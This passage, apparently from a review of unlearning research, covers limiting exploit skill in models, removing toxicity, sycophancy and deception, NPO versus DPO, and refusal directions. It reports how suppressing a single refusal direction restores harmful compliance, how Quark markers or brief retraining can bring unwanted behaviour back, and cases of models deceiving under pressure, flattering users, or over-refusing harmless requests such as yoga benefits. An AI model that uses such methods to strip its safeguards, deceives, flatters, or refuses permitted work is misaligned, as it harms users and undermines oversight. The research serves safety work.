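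Z.ai, a Chinese developer, did the opposite with GLM-5.3. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it added data and practice environments that rewarded the model for finding security flaws. The model got better at finding flaws, but its ability to build exploits grew more than its designers had expected, and Z.ai delayed releasing the weights because of the risk. GLM-5.3 and Opus 5 differ in too many ways for a firm comparison, but together they suggest that practice at finding flaws improves a model's ability to exploit them, and that a developer who wants to limit exploits should be wary of training either skill.

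### Kimi K3 as a possible natural experiment

A model may also lack part of a skill by accident. Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in July 2026, did well on general benchmarks but poorly at writing exploits. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart. One of them, ExploitBench, requires a model to write a complete working exploit for a known vulnerability. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target machine.

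TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 scored 32% overall, compared with 24% for an earlier GLM model. But K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of 41 tasks involving V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the strongest comparison models did so on 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. Refusals are unlikely to explain these results, because K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, according to NIST.

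The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a conjecture about the cause. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, that is, training K3 on Fable's best outputs. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests for help with attacks, so Claude's answers would contain plenty of programming and few exploits. A model trained on them could become a strong programmer without becoming a strong attacker. This would resemble the arithmetic experiment by Lee and colleagues, in which the student learned only what showed in the teacher's outputs, except that a filter around the teacher, rather than unlearning inside it, would have hidden the skill.

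If the conjecture were true, it would be important evidence that a company can pass on programming ability while holding back exploit skill. But it depends on an accusation about training data that outsiders cannot inspect, and there are other explanations. Moonshot may have given K3 little practice at attacks, or K3 may be a weaker model in general. In its own tests, Irregular found that K3 could solve bounded challenges in browser exploitation and memory corruption, and was particularly good at adapting published exploit techniques to turn partial access into a complete attack. These results suggest that K3's training did not leave out exploitation. The government tests were also limited, since K3's hosting arrangements allowed only a selection of them and the overall estimate of its ability relied on ExploitBench alone.

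### Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without security data

Moonshot later ran a much more informative comparison on its own model. On October 24, 2026, the company announced that it had reduced the offensive capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of K3 with far more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains.

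Moonshot noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws rose steadily as it scaled up post-training, according to Maier's (2026) summary of the announcement in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the mid-training data (selected text used between pretraining and the final stages) and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning mix. For the release, it removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

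Its test used recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, with the usual protections switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to achieve arbitrary code execution. A version trained with the security data succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 81.0% for the released version, which was trained without it.

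The two versions apparently differed only in the security data, so this comparison has the control that the Claude cases lack. Removing the data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19.0%, but left most of the skill. Allowing three attempts makes the effect look smaller than it would on a single attempt. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, the single-attempt success rate would have fallen from about 54% to about 43%.

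The significance of the drop depends on the number of tasks. The two percentages match 19 and 17 successes out of 21, which would make the difference only two tasks. With 210 tasks, the difference would be 20 tasks, or about 2.8 standard errors, which would be hard to attribute to chance. To show that the removal was selective, Moonshot would also need to compare the two versions on ordinary programming.

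So much of the skill could have survived for at least two reasons. K3.1 Pro inherited whatever K3 had learned in pretraining, which the removal didn't affect. And the general coding tasks that Moonshot kept may build most of what an exploit requires. Maier notes that the released model is still substantially better at exploits than K3, even though its additional training left out the security data. This weakens the idea that K3 had a deep gap in its knowledge, because general practice closed much of that gap.

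Moonshot did not fail by its own standard, which was to avoid releasing a model that pushed hacking ability beyond what was already available. According to the company, K3.1 Pro still trails closed models that came out three or more months earlier. In its view, defenders also benefit from open models, for example when they check old code that rarely gets a security review. A developer that wants to avoid advancing hacking ability needs to keep the skill below a certain level, which is easier than keeping it out entirely.

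TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on November 5 that the weights were available for download. Outsiders can test the released version themselves, but only Moonshot could provide the version trained with the security data. The most useful experiment would be to train the released model on security tasks and count how many it takes to reach 90.5%. If a few hundred are enough, the removal would do little to hinder an attacker.

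## How are toxic style and other dispositions removed?

A company that uses a language model to moderate a forum wants it to recognize insults, even veiled ones, but never to write them. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that filtering toxic text out of pretraining data made a model less likely to generate toxic text but also worse at identifying it.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained several copies of a model with 1 billion weights, keeping the amount of clean web text the same and adding different amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. Copies trained on more 4chan text were better at detecting toxicity, but at first they also produced more toxic text. On one set of prompts, the average toxicity score rose from 41 out of 100 with clean data to 50 when 4chan supplied 10% of the data.

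But toxicity was easier to suppress in that second copy. Weak steering, which shifts the model's activations while it generates text, lowered the toxicity score to 36 in the clean copy and 16 in the second, and the two copies remained about equally good at predicting ordinary text. Direct preference optimization lowered the scores to 39 and 27. Li, Chen and colleagues think a model trained on plenty of toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so a developer can reduce it with less effect on everything else.

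The retraining standard is a poor goal for toxicity, since a model retrained without toxic text would probably be a worse moderator. A better evaluation would measure how often the model writes toxic text in ordinary use after unlearning, and how well it still distinguishes toxic text from harmless text. The second test is practical because *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) found that aligned models make this distinction reliably. Researchers usually report tests of fluency or general knowledge instead, which don't measure this ability.

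### Subtracting toxicity

*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) introduced a large set of sentence openings that language models tend to continue with toxic text. Further training on non-toxic text made models less toxic when they wrote without a prompt, but the prompts could still lead them to produce toxic text. This raised the question of whether a model could ever fully "forget" the toxic part of its pretraining.

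Two years later, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, proposed making a model more toxic and then moving its weights the opposite way. They fine-tune a copy of the model on toxic text, which changes its weights from θ to θ_toxic. The difference between the two is called a task vector, and they subtract it from the original:

θ_new = θ − λ(θ_toxic − θ)

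The edit multiplies the change fine-tuning makes to each weight by a number λ, then subtracts the result from the original weight. If fine-tuning moves one weight from 0.50 to 0.53 and λ is 1, the new value is 0.47. A larger λ makes the edit stronger, and its value is chosen using held-out data. Xie and colleagues later used the same kind of subtraction to remove coding ability.

The experiment tested the method on GPT-2 Large, using comments from a public collection as the toxic text. An automatic classifier judged 1,000 outputs from each version of the model.

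| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | Over 10 billion |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |

Subtracting the vector cut toxic outputs from 48 to 8 and barely affected fluency, while gradient ascent destroyed the model. Subtracting a random vector of the same size changed nothing, so the reduction depended on the vector's direction.

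The method did less well on a newer model, Llama 2 7B. In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025), Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues found that it reduced toxicity from 51.4 to 17.3 on RealToxicityPrompts but only from 79.1 to 73.1 on ToxiGen, a test that includes subtler hostility toward demographic groups. The model's average score on four tests of reasoning and knowledge fell from 35.9 to 31.5.

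They blame what the toxic task vector has in common with other task vectors. Fine-tuning on toxic comments also changes the model in ways that fine-tuning on almost any text would, and subtracting those changes harms general ability. Their remedy compares the toxic vector with those of seven other fine-tuned models, trained on material such as physics books and Roman novels. It finds the directions that the vectors share and removes them:

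toxic part = V − P · V

where V is the toxic task vector for one weight matrix and P projects onto the shared directions. Subtracting only the toxic part lowered the ToxiGen score to 32.1 and the RealToxicityPrompts score to 5.9, and the average on the other four tests stayed above 34. The original method's problem was thus largely that it subtracted too much besides toxicity.

### Training on sorted outputs

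Quark, a method from Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, uses the model's own writing instead of a collection of toxic comments. The model first continues a set of prompts, and an automatic judge scores each continuation. Quark then sorts all the continuations into five equal groups, from most to least toxic, and gives each group its own marker. Finally, it trains the model to produce each group's text when that group's marker precedes the prompt. For a continuation y of prompt x in group k, training raises

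log p(y | x, marker k) − β · KL(original model ‖ current model)

The second term penalizes the model for drifting from its original predictions. In the next round, the model writes its continuations after the marker for the least toxic group, so the pool gradually becomes less toxic. The finished model also always generates text after that marker.

To test GPT-2 Large, the researchers sampled 25 continuations of each prompt:

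| Model | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Average toxicity of the worst continuation | Perplexity of the output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 52.0% | 0.527 | 11.3 |
| Proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning method | 4.4% | 0.218 | 14.3 |
| Quark | 3.5% | 0.196 | 12.5 |

If all prompts were equally risky and the samples independent, the chance that a single continuation was toxic would have fallen from about 2.9% to 0.14%. The improvement carried over to prompts from a creative writing dataset, where the share with a toxic continuation fell from 61.0% to 1.8%.

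These figures probably overstate how much Quark reduced toxicity, because Google's Perspective API supplied the training scores and also scored the test. Human raters also favored Quark, but by a smaller margin. They judged its text less toxic than the original model's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%, and saw no difference in the rest.

Quark also trains the model to write the worst group's text after that group's marker, rather than to stop writing toxic text altogether, so anyone who can choose the marker may be able to get the toxic text back. This may be harmless for a moderation company, or even useful for producing test cases, but it makes Quark a poor choice for a model with public weights.

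### A loss built for toxicity

Task vectors and Quark can both be applied to many kinds of behavior. In May 2026, Atil and colleagues argued that this generality is a mistake, and that the forget loss should depend on what the model has to forget. They cite evidence that models retrieve facts through fairly stable structures, concentrated at particular words in a sentence. Toxicity, by contrast, seems to depend on signals spread over many layers, and preference training mostly bypasses these signals instead of erasing them.

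They first tried to remove toxicity with their objective for hazardous knowledge, a variant of RMU that steers activations toward a random direction. Toxicity fell by only 2% to 3%. They then designed a loss that aims at toxicity directly. At each of several layers, they train a linear probe on an untouched copy of the model to distinguish toxic text from harmless text. The probe's weights form a vector d_i, which serves as the toxicity direction for layer i. If h_i(x) is the model's activation vector at the last token of a toxic text x, the loss is

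L_forget = average over toxic texts x of the sum over layers i of (h_i(x) · d_i)²

The loss includes the square of h · d, which is zero when the two vectors are at right angles. If d is (0.6, 0.8) and the activations h are (2, 1), the product is 2, which adds 4 to the loss. Activations of (−0.8, 0.6) would add nothing. Because the squared term is smallest at zero, pushing the activations past that point would not reduce it further. A retain term on Wikipedia text protects the rest of the model.

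Each layer needs its own direction because the probes differ widely between layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine similarity between two layers' probes was mostly below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction. The main experiments changed nine layers, three each from the early, middle and late parts of the network, and cut toxicity by 6% to 24%.

The table gives S-unlearning scores, which multiply forgetting by general ability.

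| Model | Toxicity: original | Toxicity: RMU | Toxicity: new loss | Hazardous knowledge: original | Hazardous knowledge: RMU variant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

The new loss had the best toxicity score on every model, but three of the four gains were only 0.02 or 0.03.

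Llama's score of 0.00 for hazardous knowledge almost certainly means that the model lost its general ability, not that it failed to forget. The score is the product of two factors. The forgetting factor would be zero only if the model answered every question about dangerous topics correctly, while the other factor is zero whenever the MMLU score is no better than guessing. Zero is the right score for a ruined model, but readers need both factors to know what went wrong and whether the hazardous knowledge was also erased.

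One possible cause is that the method adjusts α, the weight on the retain loss, during training to lower the total loss. Since the retain loss is never negative, a smaller α always lowers the total, but it also weakens the protection for general ability. In the toxicity experiments, the final α varied widely, from 0.41 for Olmo to 78 for Mistral.

A more basic concern is that the toxicity loss may make a model more polite by making it less able to recognize toxic text. The loss is applied while the model reads toxic text, and it weakens the signal that a probe uses to recognize such text, which a moderator needs. The model might still recognize toxicity, since the loss leaves other directions alone, but Atil and colleagues did not test this.

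### Persona vectors

Researchers can also use a probe direction without changing the model's weights. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of the truth.

To find one, researchers get the model to answer the same questions with and without the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) used 20 questions and five wordings of an instruction to display the trait, for 100 answers per trait, with another model as judge. The vector is the difference between two averages:

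v = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

A developer can use the trait vector v in three ways. The first is to detect the trait as it appears, by measuring how far new activations point along v. The second is to suppress the trait by subtracting c · v from the activations during generation, where c sets the strength. The third, called preventative steering, is to add c · v to the activations during fine-tuning on data that would otherwise teach the trait. Because the added vector already supplies the trait, training pushes the weights less toward it. The developer then stops adding the vector, and ideally the model no longer shows the trait.

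Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested preventative steering on three models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Ordinary fine-tuning on data showing sycophancy or hallucination (confidently making things up) raised the trait's measured expression to between 89% and 100%. With the strongest steering, sycophancy still reached 28% to 76%, and hallucination 70% to 95%.

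Steering against hallucination had a much larger effect on how often the models answered harmful requests. On one benchmark, the share they answered fell from 61% to 22% in Llama and from 91% to 6% in the largest Qwen model. This welcome side effect may partly have undone damage from the hallucination data, which seemed to weaken refusals. But steering against sycophancy made Llama answer slightly more harmful requests, and neither change showed up in general knowledge scores.

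Persona vectors can also change traits they weren't made for. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reduced sycophancy with vectors for general roles such as a skeptic or a judge. On one model, the best of these were 68% as effective as a vector made for sycophancy, and on another they were 98% as effective. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) found that constantly subtracting a vector consistently harmed retained knowledge, because it changes the activations even when the model is not being sycophantic. The standard procedure for finding a vector does not work well for some traits, although *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) obtained one from a related fine-tuned model.

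### Sycophancy and open-mindedness

A sycophantic model may answer a question correctly, then give in when the user insists on a wrong answer. A model that never changed its answer would avoid this error, but it would also ignore reliable evidence, such as a textbook. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) show in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that current models and methods tend to reduce one fault but increase the other.

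When a user suggested a different answer, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. Half of the suggestions corrected a wrong answer, so Opus 5's apparent resistance to sycophancy also meant rejecting many valid corrections.

The team then removed sycophancy from two open models with 7 and 8 billion weights. They estimated how much deleting each weight would reduce sycophantic answers, excluded the weights that mattered most to ordinary answers, and set to zero the 1,000 remaining weights with the largest estimated effect. Sycophancy fell, even on new questions and under new kinds of pressure, and other abilities stayed largely intact. But the models also became less responsive to experts, reference works and tool results, even when these were right.

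When the researchers repeated the search using only examples of deference to reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same as in the original search. Repeating the original search with different examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%. The two behaviors therefore share some but not all of their weights, so a more selective method may be possible.

Sycophancy may also be several dispositions under one name. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured it in 13 versions of open models, from the end of pretraining to release. Every pretrained model already deferred to claims in the prompt. The habit of abandoning an answer when the user objects was largely absent at that stage but present in every version with later training. Removing one of these habits may therefore leave the other in place.

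### Unlearning deception

Deception poses a similar problem because the model must retain the facts it is concealing. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) try to remove the link between a situation and a lie. They ask a model the same question twice, once neutrally and once under pressure, such as an instruction to keep the user happy. If only the neutral answer is truthful, they add the pair to the forget set.

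Training two models with 32 billion weights to give their neutral answers under pressure cut deception from 50.4% to 2.5% in one and from 66.6% to 0.7% in the other. But the models also learned to ignore their instructions in general. They kept only 2 of 30 harmless secrets, such as a surprise for a friend, compared with 27 and 28 before the training. Scores in mathematics and general knowledge did not reveal the problem.

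Tang and Khanna fixed most of it with two changes. They put a short note before the model's honest reasoning that acknowledges the pressure and declines to follow it, and they added a retain set of harmless instructions, roles and secrets:

L = −log p(note, honest reasoning and answer | question under pressure) − log p(original response | harmless instruction)

Deception fell to 2.5% and 1.0%, and the models kept 25 and 28 secrets. But they became less willing to accept a user's correct suggestion when they didn't know the answer, much like the models that Shapira's team pruned.

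The change was easy to reverse, however. After ten training steps on deceptive examples, automatic checks flagged 79% and 59% of answers as deceptive. The same examples made the original models deceptive on only 31% and 44% of the questions they had not previously answered deceptively, so the training mostly restored earlier behavior.

### Do separate mechanisms need separate methods?

Atil's team showed that RMU, one objective for unlearning knowledge, worked badly on toxicity. To conclude that knowledge and toxicity need different objectives, they would also have to test the toxicity loss on knowledge and apply both losses to the same layers. RMU targets the activations of a single layer, whereas the toxicity loss targets nine. When the team limited the toxicity loss to one or two layers of Llama, toxicity stayed near its original level. The number of layers may therefore explain much of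 the advantage they attribute to the loss.

The mechanism is also in doubt. Their argument relies on work that places toxicity mainly in the later feed-forward layers, but Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, reduced toxicity by changing a small set of attention heads. Both findings can be right if toxicity has several causes, but then its location is a weak guide to which loss will work best.

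One method that removed knowledge and dispositions equally well would count strongly against the claim. The nearest candidate is *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026). It computes the weight changes that would suppress the forget set, finds the 512 strongest directions among them, and shrinks the change along each in proportion to its strength. For a direction ten times as strong as the weakest of the 512, the change is cut to a tenth of its size. The strongest directions mostly reflect ordinary language and broad subject matter, and an attacker's fine-tuning easily reverses changes along them.

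Sondej and colleagues tested RepSelect on three kinds of knowledge and two dispositions, sycophancy and encouraging animal abuse, in three models. After an attacker retrained the models, the reduction that remained with RepSelect was at least four times as large as with the best of five competing methods, in all 15 combinations of model and target. Before the attack, several of those general methods suppressed the animal abuse answers in Llama about as well as RepSelect did. The study's retain set paired each abusive answer with a harmless answer to the same or a similar prompt, which may have helped more than a special loss would.

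The results for dispositions are modest in absolute terms, though. On animal abuse, retraining made each token in the unwanted answers 13% less likely. The researchers point out that over 50 tokens this compounds to a thousandfold reduction, since 0.87^50 is about 0.001. That reduction applies to one exact answer, and a model can word cruel advice in many other ways. A count of how often the retrained model gave such advice would be better evidence.

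Before unlearning, RepSelect briefly trains the model to display the unwanted behavior. Skipping this step made no difference for hazardous knowledge but lost 14% to 66% of the benefit for the two dispositions and for facts about real people. How much the step mattered depended on whether the model showed the target readily, rather than on whether the target was a fact or a disposition.

A better reason for separate methods is that the goals differ. A developer who removes knowledge of a weapon wants the model to be unable to recognize the right answer, while one who removes toxicity wants the model to still recognize toxic text. The retain set and the tests have to reflect this difference, even if the same algorithm updates the weights.

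Experiments on models with 7 or 8 billion weights can show that a method fails or has a hidden drawback, since one clear example is enough, but they are much weaker evidence for a general rule about how to remove dispositions. Atil's four models were almost the same size, yet the reductions in toxicity varied fourfold and the knowledge objective ruined one of the models. Size may also matter, as it seemed to for emergent misalignment. Tang and Khanna worked with 32-billion-weight models, which are closer in size to the largest models, but it is still unknown whether the largest models store toxicity and knowledge separately enough to need different losses.

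## How does unlearning differ from safety fine-tuning?

Tang and Khanna reduced deception mostly by training models on honest answers. Many developers would call this safety fine-tuning, which is further training that teaches a model to refuse or avoid harmful responses. In safety fine-tuning, developers collect good responses, often refusals, and reward the model for producing them, whereas in unlearning they collect bad responses and penalize the model for producing them.

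They also differ in what counts as success. Safety fine-tuning succeeds if the model recognizes a request for a bioweapon and declines it, but the same behavior fails the retraining standard, because a retrained model would have no reason to decline. The training objectives are more similar than these aims suggest. One of the most common unlearning methods is a safety fine-tuning method with one term removed from its loss function.

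### From DPO to NPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses both kinds of response. Each training example has a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l. Let r(y) be the probability that the current model gives to a response, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The loss is

L_DPO = −(1/β) · average of log σ(β log r(y_w) − β log r(y_l))

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) and β is a positive number that controls how quickly the loss levels off. Only the gap between the two responses matters. Making the preferred response ten times as likely while leaving the rejected one alone gives the same loss as leaving the preferred one alone and making the rejected one ten times less likely. DPO can therefore do well by its own measure without making a harmful response any less likely than it was.

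A forget set has only rejected responses. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, therefore dropped the term for the preferred response and doubled the constant in front:

L_NPO = −(2/β) · average of log σ(−β log r(y)) = (2/β) · average of log(1 + r(y)^β)

The second form follows because σ(−β log r) equals 1 / (1 + r^β). The model can now lower the loss only by making y less likely. Unlike the loss in gradient ascent, this loss cannot fall below zero, since the logarithm of a number above 1 is positive.

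The gradients show the difference more clearly:

gradient ascent: average of ∇ log p(y | x)

NPO: average of W · ∇ log p(y | x), where W = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start, r is 1 and so is W, which means that the first step of negative preference optimization (NPO) is the same as a step of gradient ascent. After that, W shrinks as the response becomes less likely:

| Probability of the response, relative to the original | Gradient ascent | W with β = 1 | W with β = 0.1 |
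| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One tenth | 1 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| One hundredth | 1 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| One ten-billionth | 1 | Practically 0 | 0.18 |

The rest of the gradient does not shrink on its own as the response becomes less likely. When the response is a single token with probability p, gradient ascent pushes down that token's score with a strength of 1 − p, which approaches its maximum as p approaches zero.

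The probability of a 50-token answer falls to one ten-billionth of its original value if the probability of each token falls by only 37%. A small β keeps the training signal from vanishing on long answers like this. But if β is too small, the protection disappears, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier, gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point at a constant rate, while under NPO the distance grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Taking ten times as many steps moves the weights about ten times as far under gradient ascent, but under NPO it eventually adds only a fixed distance.

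They then compared the methods on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, using a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion weights. When the model had to forget 20 of the 200 authors, only NPO with a retain term passed a statistical comparison with a retrained model while preserving most of the model's usefulness. Passing meant the two models did not differ significantly on the test, which is weaker than showing they were the same.

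The models trained with DPO often answered "I don't know", even to commonsense questions. The NPO model with a retain term gave fluent but wrong answers about the forgotten authors. A model that had never read about an author might well guess like this, so wrong answers are consistent with the retraining standard. They would be a bad result in safety fine-tuning, where a confident wrong answer about a drug dose could be worse than a refusal.

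### Treating harmful answers as the thing to forget

Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, proposed unlearning as a cheap substitute for safety fine-tuning. They argued that developers often have to pay people to write good answers, but can collect bad ones from user complaints and from red teaming, where testers deliberately provoke a model into misbehaving. They concluded that a developer with little money should first stop the bad answers, even if the model can't replace them with good ones.

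They explicitly set aside the retraining standard. The harmful answers in their forget set did not have to come from the model's training data, and they counted any harmless output as a success, including nonsense. Their loss combines three parts:

L = −ε₁ · (loss on harmful answers) + ε₂ · (loss on mismatched answers) + ε₃ · KL(original model ‖ current model)

The first part is gradient ascent. The second trains the model to respond to harmful prompts with irrelevant text taken from answers to other questions, and the third keeps its predictions on harmless questions close to the original ones. The ε's set how much each part counts.

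In a trial of gradient ascent on OPT-1.3B, a small language model, the loss on the harmful answers had risen sharply after about 200 batches, but the model was still insulting people. Training had made the answers in the forget set extremely unlikely but left many other abusive answers available. The insults stopped only after about 1,000 batches, when the model replied to the same prompts with blank space. A high loss on the forget set is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost a disposition.

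Yao and colleagues compared their method with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to make chat models helpful and safe. RLHF starts with ordinary fine-tuning on good answers. Next, a second network, the reward model, learns from human comparisons to predict which answers people prefer, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. For 200 prompts of each kind, the table shows the percentage of answers that an automatic classifier labeled harmful. Diversity is the share of distinct tokens in the answers to the training prompts.

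| Version of OPT-1.3B | Harmful, training prompts | Harmful, new prompts | Diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 47% | 53% | 0.79 |
| First stage of RLHF only | 34% | 38% | 0.80 |
| Full RLHF | 4% | 7.5% | 0.87 |
| Gradient ascent | 1% | 3% | 0.12 |
| Gradient ascent and mismatched answers | 6% | 7% | 0.83 |
| Gradient ascent and a fixed refusal | 1% | 3% | 0.86 |

Unlearning took about 2% of the computing time of full RLHF, but the paper overstates its results when it describes them as better. Plain gradient ascent beat RLHF because it mostly produced blank space and nonsense, which a classifier is unlikely to flag. When training used mismatched answers, the output looked more like language, but the advantage disappeared, with 14 harmful answers on new prompts compared with 15 for RLHF. The saving in computing time is real, but it would have been smaller against DPO, which also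 needs no separate reward model.

The last row, which matters most for the comparison with safety fine-tuning, shows what happened when the researchers replaced the irrelevant text with the sentence "I can't assist it." The harmful rate was as low as with plain gradient ascent. The high diversity score means little, because a short sentence repeats no words. This version teaches a refusal and penalizes the harmful answer at the same time. Safe Unlearning, the method trained on as few as 20 harmful questions, also does both.

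Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the distinction even less clear in *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*. They argue that unlearning is more explicit than preference training because a dataset specifies what to remove, but they criticize existing methods for giving the model no guidance on what to do afterward. After NPO on hazardous biology, one model answered a question in English with a string of line breaks but revealed the information when asked the same question in Spanish.

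Liao and colleagues' remedy is to have another model write a chain of reasoning for each item in the forget set, explaining why the request falls within the forbidden subject, followed by a coherent refusal. The target model trains on these texts, while a form of gradient ascent suppresses the original answers. This probably makes the product more useful. Liao and colleagues call the result unlearning, but a user would see a model that refuses well, and a model that can explain why a question concerns dangerous biology has kept some knowledge of the subject.

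### Toxicity after preference training

Similar objectives could still have different effects inside a model. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined what DPO changes by comparing GPT-2 Medium before and after training it to be less toxic. (They are not the team that developed UNDO.)

Their analysis concerns the feed-forward layers. Each neuron i in such a layer has an input vector k_i, which determines when the neuron is active, and an output vector v_i, which it adds to the model's activations. If x is the activation vector entering the layer, the layer adds

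sum over neurons i of m_i · v_i, where m_i = f(x · k_i)

and f is a function that stays close to zero for negative inputs. The researchers trained a linear probe to distinguish toxic comments from harmless ones, which it did with 94% accuracy. They then looked for neurons whose output vectors pointed in the same direction as the probe, and found several that make insults and obscenities more likely. Subtracting one of these vectors during generation lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, so the vector was not merely correlated with toxic text.

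DPO on about 6,000 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations lowered the score to 0.208 but hardly changed the toxic output vectors. Every set of weights that the team compared had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. Instead, many tiny adjustments in earlier layers added up to a shift in x that moved the activations away from the input vectors of the toxic neurons. If x · k_i falls from 2 to −1, for example, m_i drops from about 1.95 to −0.16, and the neuron contributes almost nothing even though its own weights are the same as before.

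To check this, Lee and colleagues made seven of the toxic neurons ten times as sensitive to their input. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before fine-tuning, and the model remained equally fluent. The edit overcomes the shift in activations without removing it, but it shows that the toxic vectors still work.

Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning placed a small, local wrapper over an old skill. DPO's change was also shallow, but it was a detour spread over many layers. Lee's team suspects that DPO's loss discourages large changes in any one place because it compares the model with the original. NPO's loss makes the same comparison, so NPO may well produce the same kind of detour. Repeating the GPT-2 analysis on a model treated with NPO would directly test whether the two methods differ in depth, but none of the studies discussed here has done so.

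### Why further training can miss a dormant circuit

The formula for the feed-forward layer also suggests why more of the same training would not remove the output vector v_i. The gradient for v_i is proportional to m_i, so once fine-tuning has brought m_i close to zero, further training on the same toxic prompts barely changes v_i.

In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that simple unlearning methods, too, only make harmful circuits dormant, and that gradients then cannot locate those circuits to erase them. They ran hundreds of small experiments before settling on a method. Almost everything they tried raised the loss on the forget set, but relearning typically restored the target immediately.

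Their method, MUDMAN, reactivates the unwanted circuits before trying to remove them. At intervals, it copies the model and trains the copy on the forget set, as an attacker would. It then calculates the unlearning gradient in the copy, where these circuits are active. Before applying the gradient to the main model, it discards the change to any weight that unlearning and protecting the retain set would move in opposite directions. It also rescales the gradient so that unlearning does not slow down as training goes on.

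The researchers targeted a skill, writing Python, and hazardous biology. They represented the Python skill with thousands of functions stripped of their English comments. They tested three models with 14 million to 1 billion weights and always measured forgetting after a round of retraining. The paper reports a 40% improvement over TAR, an earlier method that also trains against a simulated attacker. Most of the gain came from discarding the conflicting changes.

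For Python, however, the researchers measured how well the model predicted code, so the result does not show whether it could still write a working program. They also leave open whether MUDMAN removes an ability or only makes it harder to recover. Switching neurons off can make recovery harder. The researchers found that changing the weights that can do this worked best, probably because retraining cannot easily reach a fully inactive neuron. Gradient-Sealed Unlearning relies on the same effect.

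### Refusal as a direction

Safety fine-tuning usually trains models to refuse requests rather than to avoid a toxic style. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found, in each one, a single direction in the activations that largely governed whether the model refused. Suppressing that direction made the models comply with many harmful requests they had previously declined, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

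Suppressing one direction brought back the harmful answers and changed the models' other abilities little. This could not have happened if refusal training had removed the knowledge behind those answers. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that, at least in these models, refusal training changed a disposition and left the abilities intact.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found a separate direction for each. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of vague requests or of tasks beyond the model's abilities. However, pushing models along the different directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing more and refusing too much. The paper attributes this to a shared core of internal features for refusing, plus features specific to each category that affect the style of the refusal.

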